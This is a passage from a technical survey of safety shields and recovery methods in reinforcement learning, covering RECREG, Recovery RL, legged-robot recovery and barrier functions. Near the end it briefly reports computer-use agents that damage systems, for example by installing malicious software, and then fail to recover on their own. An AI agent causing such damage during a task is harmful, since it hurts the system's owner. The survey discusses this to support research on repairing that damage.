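A further problem is that step-by-step moment matching treats the model's errors at different steps as independent, which affects the size of the ellipsoids. But if the model overestimates the brakes by 5% in some state, it probably overestimates them in neighbouring states too, because the same few observations determine all these predictions. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* pointed out this hidden independence assumption in 2019, and Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, showed that earlier work on propagating uncertainty had wrongly made it.

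Errors that repeat at every step build up faster than independent errors, which partly cancel. If the unknown error in position has a standard deviation of s per step and nothing corrects it, the total error after 20 steps has a standard deviation of √20 s ≈ 4.5s when the errors are independent and 20s when the same error repeats. An ellipsoid that extends to 3.82 of the smaller standard deviations extends to only 0.85 of the larger ones, so with a repeated error the state would lie beyond it on a given side about 20% of the time.

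Feedback reduces the problem. If the backup rule halves the deviation at every step, its standard deviation settles at 1.15s when errors are independent and 2s when they repeat. With repeated errors, the probability that the state lies beyond the ellipsoid on one side is about 1.4%, still about two hundred times the 0.007% that the normal distribution gives for 3.82 standard deviations.

These are worst cases, in which all the uncertainty comes from one constant error. After long training, most of the remaining uncertainty may come from disturbances, which really are independent. The backup policy in the obstacle tasks is closer to the unfavourable case, because it brakes the point but never corrects its position.

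Comparing the ellipsoids with sampled trajectories could reveal such an error. Goodall plots 50 samples from one cart-pole state, and the ellipsoids contain all of them. If each trajectory truly had a 5% chance of escaping, all 50 would still stay inside about 8% of the time.

### Violations before calibration

Goodall reports temporary safety violations early in training and attributes them to imperfect calibration. The 100% safety figures in the results table are from the end of training. The abstract's claim of exploration "without compromising safety" does not hold for the early period, as the learning curves show.

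The violations could come from poor early estimates of the Gaussian process's length-scales and noise, which the program has to make from the first few observations. An untrained Gaussian process should give cautious predictions, with wide ranges wherever it has no data, but if the program estimates a length-scale of 5 where 1 would be right, the ranges become too narrow at unvisited states, as in the example with one observation. Goodall does not trace the violations to a particular setting.

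The training procedure begins by filling its memory with "random experience" and calls the shield only afterwards. These unshielded actions do no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine they would need some other protection.

Koller and colleagues describe a safer way to collect the first data. Their backup controller keeps the system safe inside its region even if the learned model is poor, so engineers can start there. Berkenkamp and colleagues similarly start with a policy that is safe only in a small region. Their algorithm chooses informative actions that it can prove safe, and enlarges the region as the model improves. In their simulation, the algorithm improved the policy for an inverted pendulum without the pendulum ever falling.

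Goodall's algorithm has no test that decides when the model is calibrated. Engineers could count how often the real next state falls outside the range the model predicted. The memory holds 1,000 steps by default. After that many steps without a miss, engineers could conclude only that the miss rate is below about 0.3%, which is thirty times the per-step risk. That bound would apply only to predictions one step ahead, in the kinds of states the system has visited. In later work, Goodall and Belardinelli likewise claim safety guarantees for the deep version of RECREG only if its model is correctly calibrated.

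### What a wider ellipsoid would repair

Even with a perfect model and exactly normal predictions, z = 3.82 does not give the promised 99.99%. The number comes from the normal distribution of a single variable. In several dimensions a state has more directions in which to leave the ellipsoid:

| State variables | Probability inside the ellipsoid at z = 3.82 |
|---|---|
| 2 (mountain car) | 99.93% |
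| 4 (cart-pole) | 99.4% |
| 11 (Hopper) | about 80% |

According to Goodall's proof, each ellipsoid contains at least 1 − ε_t of the probability. For the cart-pole, however, 0.56% lies outside, which is 56 times the permitted 0.01%.

A state outside the ellipsoid may still be safe, however, because failure means crossing a face of the safe set. For a single face, only the distance in one direction matters. If the ellipsoid just touches the face, the probability that the state is beyond that face is 1 − Φ(3.82), or about 0.007%. This z is therefore correct for one face at one time.

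The cart-pole's safe set has four faces, two for the cart's position and two for the pole's angle. A 20-step recovery therefore has 80 opportunities to fail, and the union bound limits their total probability to 0.53%. Summed over the 200 steps of a run, this bound exceeds 100%, so it can't support the 98% guarantee. The actual risk should be far lower, because an ellipsoid can hardly touch all four faces at once, step after step, and still end in the invariant set, but the proof would have to account for that.

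A larger z closes this gap without extra computation. Each of the 80 opportunities for a violation may have a probability of at most 10⁻⁴/80, which requires z ≈ 4.7 and makes the ellipsoids 23% wider. At a predicted angle of 0.15 radians, the largest standard deviation that passes the check drops from 0.0156 to 0.0127. The faces of the invariant set add further opportunities at the last step, but even a hundred faces would raise z only to about 4.9. With a recovery of 100 steps, the safe set's four faces alone would require a z of about 5.0.

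A wider ellipsoid can also account for β if engineers have a justified value for it. The program has to include β at every step and carry the enlarged set forward, as Koller and colleagues do, rather than enlarge the finished ellipsoids, because an error at one step changes the state from which the next prediction starts. This can become very conservative. If the dynamics can stretch differences by 20% per step, an error allowance of 1 unit per step grows to 187 units after 20 steps. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) reduces this growth by drawing whole functions from the model and following each one through time. Only the small uncertainty that the samples don't cover then grows this way. Because each sampled function stays the same throughout its trajectory, the method also captures errors that repeat.

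For predictions that are not Gaussian, a larger z helps only if the probability in the tails is limited. For any distribution with a known mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of exceeding the mean by z standard deviations to 1/(1 + z²). To keep the total probability across 80 opportunities within 10⁻⁴, z would have to be about 894. Hardly any action would pass such a check, so the guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that predictions are nearly Gaussian.

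A fixed z cannot correct a wrong covariance. Early in training, a badly estimated length-scale may make the standard deviation too small by an unknown factor that differs from state to state. If the formulas leave out future disturbances, the calculated uncertainty keeps shrinking as the model learns, and any fixed multiple of it shrinks too.

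## Recovery policies that are learned

A linear backup controller works only near an equilibrium, so Goodall's simulated robot could stand but not hop. A backup policy trained by reinforcement learning could recover from a much wider range of states, and engineers would not have to derive it from equations of motion. However, nobody can prove in advance that such a policy works, so the shield has to estimate from data how often it fails.

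### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained two policies side by side, one for reward and one for recovery. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of each proposed action:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the state s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. With γ = 1, Q would be the probability of any future violation. With a smaller γ, later violations count for less.

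If Q exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead of the learned policy. The recovery policy is trained to choose actions with the lowest possible Q.

A critic can learn what is dangerous only from examples of violations, so Thananjeyan and colleagues collected some on purpose before training began, for instance by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm must pull one block out from among others without toppling any, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. The method did much worse without this preparation. Switching off later updates to the critic and recovery policy hurt performance less.

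Recovery RL was tested on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and about 3 times on the robot. Violations still happened, and in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when they did. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy took over too late or failed to avert it.

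Thananjeyan and colleagues left formal guarantees to future work. The method does not ensure that the critic is accurate or that the recovery policy succeeds.

### Whose risk the critic measures

Goodall and Belardinelli criticise Recovery RL for blocking too many actions. They argue that its critic should estimate the risk of handing over to the backup policy for good, but instead estimates the risk of the combined policy, in which the learned policy may act again at the next step. Elsewhere they write that the critic estimates the risk of the learned policy alone. The Recovery RL paper supports the first description. It trains the critic on data from the combined policy because the learned policy never acts unfiltered.

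The criticism is correct if both methods use the same threshold. The combined policy is at least as risky as the safest possible policy, so its critic, if exact and undiscounted, blocks every action that RECREG's fully trained shield would block, and perhaps others.

But the extra blocking can limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose a robot meets ten icy patches in ten steps. Each crossing has a 1% chance of causing a crash, and the backup policy can go around the patch without risk. The learned policy always chooses to cross. If the shield's critic assumes that the backup policy takes over after each crossing, the estimated risk is 1% every time. With a threshold of 5%, the shield allows all ten crossings, and the robot crashes in 9.6% of runs. A critic for the combined policy also includes the risk of later crossings. With that critic, the shield blocks the first five crossings and allows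 the last five, which keeps the risk of the whole run at 4.9%.

If a 5% risk limit for the whole run were divided equally among the steps, RECREG's shield would allow only 0.5% per step and block all ten crossings. Recovery RL's critic is less restrictive here under the same overall limit.

In the RECREG paper's comparison, Goodall and Belardinelli gave Recovery RL a threshold of 0.1% in a task with 40 steps and a total budget of 4%, dividing the budget equally among the steps. But Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of the whole remaining run, so 4% would have been the closer equivalent. They used equal shares in most of the other tasks too, which probably made Recovery RL look more cautious than it needs to be.

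A deeper problem is that Recovery RL defines risk circularly. The critic's estimate depends on which actions the shield will block later, and the shield blocks actions according to the critic. RECREG avoids this by measuring risk under the backup policy, which does not depend on the shield's decisions, so its estimates are much easier to analyse.

### Rules that depend on history

RECREG can also enforce rules about sequences of events. Goodall and Belardinelli test this on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One of their rules requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps (about two seconds of play) of picking up a diver.

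The submarine's position alone does not show whether it is about to break this rule. At the same depth, it may be safe with 25 steps left but unable to avoid breaking the rule with 5. RECREG adds the missing information with a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur.

For the surfacing rule, the automaton needs one state for "no deadline", thirty for the number of steps left and one for "rule broken". The total of 32 matches the paper's appendix, though the main text gives 31. Picking up a second diver doesn't require another countdown, because surfacing in time for the first diver also meets the later deadline.

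RECREG then combines the game state and the automaton state into one state. The rule becomes "never enter the state *rule broken*", so a shield can handle it like any other safe set.

Suppose the submarine is 12 moves below the surface and each upward move has a 90% chance of succeeding. The learned policy selects staying at this depth for one more step to shoot a shark, and the shield allows a risk of up to 1% per action.

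| Steps left before the action | Risk if the submarine stays one step, then rises | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03% | allow |
| 18 | 0.5% | allow |
| 17 | 1.7% | override |
| 15 | 15.8% | override |

Engineers have to supply the automaton and a way to detect its events, such as picking up a diver, but they do not have to supply the game's dynamics.

RECREG works for any rule that a finite automaton can monitor and whose violations always become visible after finitely many steps. "Rescue a diver at some point" does not qualify, because the submarine could still rescue one later, however long it has waited. The rule would qualify if it had a deadline.

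### Training the backup policy

The backup policy receives a cost of 1 when the automaton enters "rule broken" and no cost before that. It learns to minimise the expected total cost.

Ordinary discounting would distort this goal. Suppose one action leads to certain failure after 100 steps, and another has a 40% chance of failure at the next step but is permanently safe otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the discounted failure probability is about 0.37 for the first action and about 0.40 for the second. The policy would choose the first action, even though it always leads to failure, because the failure comes later.

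Goodall and Belardinelli therefore use eventual discounting, which applies no discount until a violation has occurred. Every violation then has the same cost, whenever it happens, and the expected cost is proportional to the probability of ever breaking the rule. They prove that a policy with the lowest expected cost is also the safest possible from every state.

In Seaquest, the safest policy for the surfacing rule might go up and avoid all divers. It would earn little reward, but a backup policy does not need to earn any.

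The automaton makes the state space larger. One test task has a grid of 225 squares and a 22-state automaton, which gives 4,950 combined states. Learning about each of them separately would be slow, but the automaton's transitions are known, so after each move the program can work out what would have happened for every other automaton state and update those entries too. In Seaquest, one observed upward move would update the entries for all thirty values of the countdown. When Goodall and Belardinelli switched this off in the grid task, the backup policy learned more slowly and the measured safety was low.

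### Three ways to compute the risk

For systems with finitely many states, RECREG has three modes for computing the risk of an action followed by the backup policy.

| Mode | Known in advance | How the shield gets the risk | When the guarantee begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | the rule and all transition probabilities | calculates it before training | at the first training step |
| Model-based | the rule | estimates the probabilities from counts, then calculates or simulates H steps | after enough visits to every state and action, with a stated confidence |
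| Model-free | the rule | learns a table of risks over H steps | only in the limit of endless training |

The exact mode computes the safest backup policy along with its risks, so only the reward remains to be learned.

The model-based mode has to allow for errors in its estimates. In the submarine example, suppose 47 of the first 50 upward moves succeeded. The program would estimate a success rate of 94%. With 17 steps left, it would put the risk of staying at 0.2%, when the true risk is 1.7%, and would wrongly allow the action. A sample at least this lucky occurs about one time in four.

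The proof therefore requires a safety margin. If the estimate may be wrong by up to ε′, the shield should accept an action only when the estimated risk is at most ε_t − ε′. Goodall and Belardinelli list an ε′ of 0.0005 for their experiments on small tasks. With equal shares, the risk allowed per step is smaller than this in several tasks, including 0.000125 in the first bridge crossing. In those tasks the margin would exceed the allowance, so no action could pass.

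The model-free mode stores one risk for each state, action and number of remaining steps k:

R_k(s, a) = E[1 if s′ breaks the rule, otherwise R_{k−1}(s′, backup action)]

Each observed step moves the corresponding entries closer to the right-hand side. The check then takes one table lookup. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the agent visits every state and action infinitely often, the shield's decisions become correct after some finite time. However, there is no test for whether that time has come, so engineers cannot use the theorem to determine when the system is safe to use.

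Both learning modes need experience of every action in every state, including the dangerous actions that a working shield would block. The automaton helps with rules like the surfacing deadline, because the submarine can learn how fast it rises while it has no diver on board. But if the rule is to stay out of lava, the agent has to try moves at the edge of the lava to learn how often it slips in.

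### Danger that appears too late

RECREG's learning modes check only that the rule is very unlikely to be broken within H steps, whereas Goodall's shield checks for a return to an invariant set. RECREG's check can therefore approve an action that makes a later crash unavoidable, as in the car example with too short a horizon.

Goodall and Belardinelli exclude such cases by assuming that there is a finite horizon H\* such that any action whose eventual risk is at least ε_t also has a risk of at least ε_t within H\* steps. Their example is a car too close to an obstacle to stop, which will hit it within a bounded time. In practice, they suggest increasing H until the system reaches the desired safety.

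The assumption can be checked by hand for the media-streaming task. A player removes a packet from a buffer with probability 0.7 at each step. The agent can add packets fast, with probability 0.9 and a cost of 1, or slowly, with probability 0.1 and no cost. The buffer must not run empty during a 40-step run. The allowed risk is 4% for the run, or 0.1% per step if divided equally, and the listed horizon is H = 5.

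The following figures assume that at most one packet arrives and at most one leaves per step, independently. "Slow" means one slow step followed by a backup policy that always adds packets fast.

| Packets in the buffer | Risk of "slow" within 5 steps | Risk of "slow" over a full run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0015% | about 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.065% | about 1.2% |

Both actions pass the five-step check, although their real risks are 3 and 12 times the allowance. Even at the fast rate, the buffer gains only 0.2 packets per step on average, so it stays low for a long time. The shield would need a horizon of about 14 steps to reject both actions.

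A learned policy that saves money by choosing "slow" whenever the check allows would keep the buffer at around three or four packets. The buffer would then have about a 0.2% chance of running empty at each step, and over 25 such steps the total risk would exceed the 4% allowance. This could explain the exact mode's 4.9% failure rate in this task if that mode also looked only five steps ahead, but the rate could also be due to chance.

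In an endless run, the buffer would eventually empty under any policy, so the assumption would hold only with a horizon so long that the shield rejects every action.

For the surfacing rule in Seaquest, the countdown limits the delay. Any violation must appear within 30 steps after the submarine picks up a diver, and the shield looks 50 steps ahead. The other Seaquest rule, which forbids running out of oxygen, being hit or surfacing without a diver, is harder. If the submarine is low on oxygen and has no diver on board, a violation may become unavoidable well before the last two seconds, but the shield looks only 30 steps ahead for this rule.

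### Learning from images

Tables of states don't work when the agent's only input is pixels. For Seaquest and the simulated vehicles of Safety Gym, Goodall and Belardinelli built RECREG on DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a compressed model of its environment from images. The system can then train policies on sequences of events that this model generates.

At each check, the shield imagines 512 futures of this kind, which begin with the learned policy's action and continue with the backup policy. A part of the model that is trained to predict costs estimates whether each future breaks the rule. The program can also use a critic to estimate dangers beyond the end of these futures, which would partly make up for a short horizon.

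The automaton still runs during real play and labels each violation, but the imagined futures do not include its state, so the model's memory has to keep track of the countdown. Goodall and Belardinelli see this as an advantage because the program need not build the combined state space. However, the network can make mistakes in a countdown that the automaton would give exactly.

Most of the guarantees do not carry over:

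- The bound on the number of visits applies only to a finite list of states, so nothing shows when the model is accurate enough.
- Both policies are neural networks, and the proof that the backup policy becomes the safest possible one covers only tables.
- The listed error margin ε′ is 0.01, as large as the per-step risk. If the shield subtracted it, an action would pass only if none of the 512 futures broke the rule. The printed algorithm leaves the margin out.
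- The paper's own formula requires about 106,000 simulated futures for this margin and a confidence of 99%.

The deep version of RECREG tolerates a 1% risk at each step, which is too high to guarantee safety over a whole episode, even if the risk estimates are correct. It is therefore best judged by its measured violations.

### A robot that runs at three metres per second

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2024) puts a learned recovery policy on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. An agile policy drives the robot towards a goal at up to 3.1 m/s. When a collision threatens, the recovery policy takes over and follows commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning.

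A value network trained on 200,000 simulated episodes of the agile policy determines when to switch to the recovery policy. Its output V should be negative if the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision. The recovery policy takes over when V is −0.05 or higher, a threshold set slightly below zero to allow for errors in the network.

The recovery also uses the same network. The program searches for the speed and turning rate that would bring the robot closest to its goal while keeping V below −0.05, so that the agile policy could safely continue from there. The search takes at most five rounds of gradient descent, which is fast enough to run on the robot's own computer. The recovery policy in Recovery RL also aims for low critic values, but this program solves for a new best command whenever recovery is active.

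The network measures the risk of letting the agile policy continue, whereas RECREG measures the risk of handing over to the backup policy. He and colleagues can therefore train the network on recorded runs of one fixed policy, which makes learning simpler and more stable. But the switching rule does not depend on whether the recovery policy can still prevent the collision, so it may intervene earlier than necessary or too late. It may also intervene when there is no danger, because V is positive whenever the agile policy fails to reach the goal, even if it would only get stuck.

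The search also predicts the robot's position 0.05 seconds ahead as if the robot were already moving as commanded. Slowing from 3.1 m/s to 1.5 m/s, the highest forward speed commanded in training, would take a deceleration of more than 3 g in that time. The real robot needs longer, so the threshold has to cover the difference. To help the robot brake hard, the training let the recovery policy touch the ground with the robot's knees, which the agile policy must avoid.

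All the training took place in simulation, mostly among cylinders with a radius of 40 cm. He and colleagues then ran the robot in real surroundings with a depth camera:

| Place | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hall with fixed and moving obstacles | 2.1 m/s | 2.9 m/s |
| Dim corridor with moving people | 1.5 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Outdoors, with rubbish bins and a grassy slope | 2.3 m/s | 3.0 m/s |

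The robot also dodged a swinging leg, a pushchair and a person walking in the snow. Lindahl (2024), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, describes further tests in which people jumped in front of it. These runs show that a learned recovery policy can work outside a simulator at speeds that most earlier systems avoided, but they do not bound the failure rate in other surroundings. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to robots whose load and grip on the ground change.

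Recent work on robot arms uses similar switching rules. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a learned model predicts whether the learned policy will fail in the next few steps, and a recovery policy acts if the predicted risk is too high. *SEVI* (2026) trains its recovery policy on demonstrations in which people steered the robot away from near-failures by remote control. It used 200 demonstrations for the task of plugging in a USB connector. The recovery policy learns only to move the robot back to where the learned policy can resume, which is easier than inserting the plug.

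### Agents that act through language

Software agents built on language models usually have a filter that blocks harmful output, but blocking is a poor backup policy for an agent steering a car towards an obstacle. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a small language model, ReGuard, to act as both safety critic and backup policy. The critic estimates how small a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget, will become. If it predicts that the margin will fall to zero, ReGuard chooses the next action.

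In a simple driving simulation described in text, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it drove by itself. A version that received the car's exact position reached it safely in 85.2%. ReGuard's critic correctly classified as recoverable 99% of the actions from which its backup policy could recover. It also misclassified as recoverable 44% of the actions from which the policy could not recover, which is the dangerous kind of error for a shield.

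Another experiment showed why the critic and the backup policy have to fit together. Pandya and colleagues paired a good backup policy with a filter that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. The success rate hardly improved, because the filter often reacted too late for recovery to be possible.

ReGuard can also protect a system it does not control directly. In one test, it gave written advice to a simulated human driver, played by another language model. It gave advice at 62% of the steps, and the share of runs that ended in failure fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the simulated driver ignored any advice that didn't sound urgent, the drop was much smaller, from 67.8% to 57.1%.

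Pandya and colleagues note that their method needs a simulator that reliably reports the consequences of actions, which many tasks for software agents lack. Agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard also seem poor at recovering by themselves. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that they performed better when experimenters returned them to a correct earlier state, but lacked the tendency and the ability to return to one on their own.

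It can be unclear what state a computer-use agent should return to. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to compare plans for repairing damage that an agent had already done, such as installing malicious software. Pairs of people who judged the same plans agreed only slightly more often than chance. Everyone accepts that a cart-pole should recover to upright, but a damaged computer may have several acceptable repaired states, and the choice among them depends on what its owner values.

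## Returning after the safe set has been left

If the model is wrong or the recovery policy acts too late, the system can enter a forbidden state. The theorems in the two 2026 papers do not cover what happens next. Goodall assumes that a run begins in the invariant set, and counts only states inside the safe set as recoverable. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the backup policy's risk is below ε at the start, but in a forbidden state that risk is already 100%.

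### What the shields do in a forbidden state

Goodall's check fails in every forbidden state because the first ellipsoid is centred outside the safe set. The backup policy therefore stays in control until the system happens to return to the safe set, and some backup policies never bring it back.

In the road task, a point travelling at twice the speed limit would take about 50 steps to slow to the limit under the backup policy, even without disturbances, whereas full braking would take five. In the obstacle tasks, the backup policy only brakes. If a point comes to rest inside a forbidden rectangle, the shield prolongs the violation by overriding every attempt to drive out, and the point stays there apart from slow drift.

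Goodall's cart-pole runs end as soon as the system leaves the safe set, so they cannot show a recovery, though one would often be physically possible. The pole's limit is 12 degrees from vertical. To push back a motionless pole at 13 degrees, the cart has to accelerate at a little over 2 m/s², and with the paper's constants it can reach about 9 m/s².

RECREG's automaton defines a violation as a history that no continuation can repair, so every violation is permanent. A submarine that surfaces one step late is treated the same as one that never surfaces. Every action after the violation has the same cost, so training does not teach the backup policy to surface once it is late.

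Engineers can partly avoid this by making the rule require a return by a deadline. For example, the rule could be "Whenever the car exceeds the speed limit, it must get back below the limit within five steps." This needs only a countdown, like the surfacing rule in Seaquest. Speeding for three steps no longer breaks the rule, and RECREG can enforce the deadline. But if the car misses the deadline, the violation is again permanent.

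Besides a fixed fallback such as braking, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests taking the safest action available. This works while failure is likely but has not yet happened. Once it has happened, every action has a calculated risk of 100%, so the shield cannot rank them.

### Correcting an output within k steps

Bloem and colleagues use "recovery" in a different sense. Their shield corrects a digital circuit's outputs instantly, so the combined system obeys the rules even while the circuit makes an error. The recovery period is the time until the shield goes back to copying the circuit's outputs.

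A k-stabilizing shield may deviate from the circuit's output only once the circuit has produced an output that would make a violation unavoidable for some future inputs. It may then deviate for at most k consecutive steps, including the current one. This limit holds for any circuit and any inputs, provided the circuit makes no second error during the recovery period. If it does, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but may deviate without limit.

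Bloem and colleagues tested this on the traffic-light controller. One rule requires both roads to have a red light before the green passes from one to the other, and they planted a bug that occasionally skipped this phase. When the controller switched the green directly from the farm road to the highway, the shield showed red to both roads for one step. The controller's next output, green for the highway, was then legal, so the shield copied it after a single step of correction (k = 1).

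A deviation can end before the circuit has recovered. In another test, a circuit that controls access to a shared data bus miscounted a transfer and tried to start the next one too early. The shield blocked the start with a single correction. The circuit then acted as if the new transfer had begun, and it took three more steps to match the real state of the bus again. Its outputs during those steps were legal, so they did not count as deviations.

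For some rules, no finite k exists. Suppose a rule allows a circuit to follow either pattern A forever or pattern B forever, but the circuit's first output fits neither. The shield has to pick a pattern before the circuit's output shows which one it will follow. If the circuit then follows the other, the shield has to correct it forever.

*Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) recounts a criticism by Wu and colleagues that k-stabilizing shields cannot handle bursts of errors. Wu's shield has no fixed recovery period and keeps the deviation as small as possible at each step. Bloem and colleagues had already described a simpler remedy, which is to restart the count after every error instead of entering the fail-safe mode.

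None of these shields can return a robot from a forbidden position, because they can instantly replace a faulty command but not the robot's position.

### Barrier functions outside the safe set

To bring a physical system back over several steps, a controller needs a measure of how far outside the safe set it is. A barrier function h provides one. It is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside. For a car in a 50 km/h zone, one choice is

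h = (50 − speed) / 10,

so h = −1 at 60 km/h. The controller must choose actions that satisfy

h(t+1) ≥ (1 − γ) h(t),

where γ is a rate between 0 and 1, unrelated to the discount factor. Inside the safe set, the right-hand side is never negative, so the car stays within the limit. Outside, the condition forces the car to lose at least a fraction γ of its excess speed at every step.

With γ = 0.2 and a start at h = −1, h is guaranteed to be at least −0.8 after one step, −0.64 after two and −0.51 after three. After 10 steps the bound is −0.8¹⁰ ≈ −0.11, or about 51.1 km/h. The bound approaches zero but never reaches it, so the condition alone guarantees only that the car gets closer and closer to the limit. The car may return to the limit if it brakes harder than required.

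Xu, Tabuada and colleagues proved the corresponding result for continuous time in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016). They assumed that the condition holds throughout an open region D that contains the safe set. The function that equals 0 inside the safe set and −h outside it then decreases along every path through the part of D outside the safe set. The safe set is therefore asymptotically stable, so nearby states stay near it and converge to it.

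The condition has to hold outside the safe set as well as inside. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) gives the example of a one-variable system, dx/dt = xu, with safe set x ≥ 0. A controller that always sets u = 1 keeps x in the safe set if it starts there. But if a disturbance pushes x to −0.1, the same controller drives it further away, to −0.27 after one unit of time and −0.74 after two.

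An older kind of barrier function grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, so it cannot describe states outside the set. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives this as a reason for using h instead. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) makes the same change for discrete-time systems.

The size of D depends on how strong the controls are. Suppose the car's brakes can remove 9 km/h per step. With γ = 0.2, the car must lose a fifth of its excess speed each step, which it can do only while the excess is at most 45 km/h, so the guarantee extends up to 95 km/h. With γ = 0.1, it extends up to 140 km/h, but the guaranteed return is slower.

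Xu and colleagues show that the safe set still attracts outside states under a disturbance that is small and shrinks to zero at the edge of the set. If a small disturbance persists, only a larger set around the safe set is guaranteed to attract them. Suppose a downhill slope missing from the model adds 0.5 km/h per step. The car then loses a fifth of its excess speed but gains 0.5 km/h, so it may settle at 52.5 km/h instead of returning to the limit.

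*High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) extends the attraction result to systems in which the control affects h only indirectly. For example, a force on a cart first changes how fast the pole is turning and only later changes its angle.

*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) extends the idea to systems with unknown parameters, which the controller estimates as it runs. If a disturbance or a poor estimate has put the system in an unsafe state, the filter steers it towards a sequence of safe sets that change over time. Convergence is again guaranteed, but with no limit on how long it takes.

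*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* starts with the region of attraction, a large invariant set that can withstand an artificial disturbance, and scales it down by a factor ν to get the certified safe set. The filter then brings the system back to the safe set from anywhere in the larger set. In high dimensions, the safe set can be much smaller than the original. With ν = 0.9 and 20 state variables, it keeps only about 12% of the volume.

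### A deadline for the return

The car can meet a deadline if the controller aims for a point inside the safe set instead of its edge. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications*, use a condition of this kind, which can be written as

h(t+1) ≥ (1 − γ) h(t) + γη, with η > 0.

The gap between h and η now shrinks by a fraction γ at every step, so h must pass zero on its way to η. This takes at most

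log((η − h(0)) / η) / log(1 / (1 − γ))

steps, rounded up to a whole number. With γ = 0.2, h(0) = −1 and η = 0.1, the formula gives 10.7, so the car is back at or below the limit within 11 steps. In terms of speed, η = 0.1 means that the car steers towards 49 km/h instead of 50.

A larger η can also make up for a persistent disturbance if η is greater than the disturbance divided by γ. For the slope, this means aiming below 47.5 km/h.

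| Speed aimed for | Speed added by the slope per step | Highest possible speed after 10 steps | Guaranteed return to 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | none | 51.1 km/h | no deadline |
| 50 km/h | 0.5 km/h | 53.3 km/h | none |
| 49 km/h | none | 50.2 km/h | within 11 steps |
| 47 km/h | 0.5 km/h | 50.6 km/h | within 14 steps |

Inside the safe set, the stricter condition would needlessly force a car at 49.5 km/h to keep slowing down. A controller can switch back to the ordinary condition once the system is back in the set. Ahmadi and colleagues designed the stricter condition for tasks in which robots must eventually reach a goal, and they also apply it only until the deadline.

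The condition must hold throughout the domain, and it is harder to satisfy than the ordinary barrier condition. If the brakes are too weak to make the required progress from some state, the deadline for returning to the safe set does not hold from that state.

### Planning with temporary violations

Barrier conditions require progress toward the safe set at every step, but sometimes a violation has to increase before it can decrease. Suppose a car must stay at least 5 m from a wall. It is 6 m away, moving toward the wall, and needs 2 m to stop. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will stop 4 m from the wall, and only then can it reverse.

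A predictive safety filter cannot handle this case. At every step, it searches for a plan of N actions that satisfies all the constraints and ends in a known safe set, called the terminal set. Among the valid plans, it picks one whose first action is closest to the learned policy's proposal. No valid plan exists for the car, so the filter returns no action.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, solve this problem by allowing violations in the plan at a price. Each planned state x_i receives a slack ξ_i ≥ 0, the amount by which it may exceed its constraint. The program first finds the plan with the lowest total price:

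h_PB(x) = min [ α ξ_N + ‖ξ₀‖ + ‖ξ₁‖ + … + ‖ξ_{N−1}‖ ]

The last slack ξ_N measures how far from the terminal set the plan ends, and α is a large weight. The limits on the motors or brakes have no slack, because the machine cannot exceed them. The program then holds these slacks fixed and searches for the plan whose first action is closest to the learned policy's proposal, so the policy can still influence the action during a recovery.

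Minimising slack does not by itself ensure a return, because the total may stay the same from one step to the next. Wabersich and Zeilinger add two requirements that make it fall:

- **Stricter constraints later in the plan.** The constraint on the i-th planned state is tighter by a margin Δ_i, which starts at zero and grows with i. With a margin of 0.1 m per step, a planned position that is 1 m too close to the wall needs a slack of 1.6 m at planned step 6. One step later the same position is at planned step 5 and needs only 1.5 m.
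- **A barrier function at the end of the plan.** If the plan cannot yet reach the terminal set, this function ensures that the next plan can end closer to it.

h_PB is provably a barrier function itself if α is large enough and the other assumptions hold. (Here, zero means safe and positive values mean unsafe.) The states with h_PB = 0 form an asymptotically stable set, and from any of them the filter can find a plan with no violations. Because of the extra margins, this set is slightly smaller than the set of states the original filter could handle.

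The system is guaranteed to return to the safe set from any state with h_PB(x) ≤ αc, where c is a level up to which the terminal barrier function is valid. Outside this region, the optimisation still finds an action, but the system may not return. A larger α lets the system recover from larger violations, until the optimisation becomes numerically difficult.

The theorem sets no deadline for returning to the safe set, but its proof limits the total violation. At each step, h_PB falls by at least the size of the current violation, so all violations from now on add up to at most the starting value of h_PB. If h_PB starts at 10 m for the car, the car can be 1 m too close for at most 10 steps, or 10 cm too close for at most 100.

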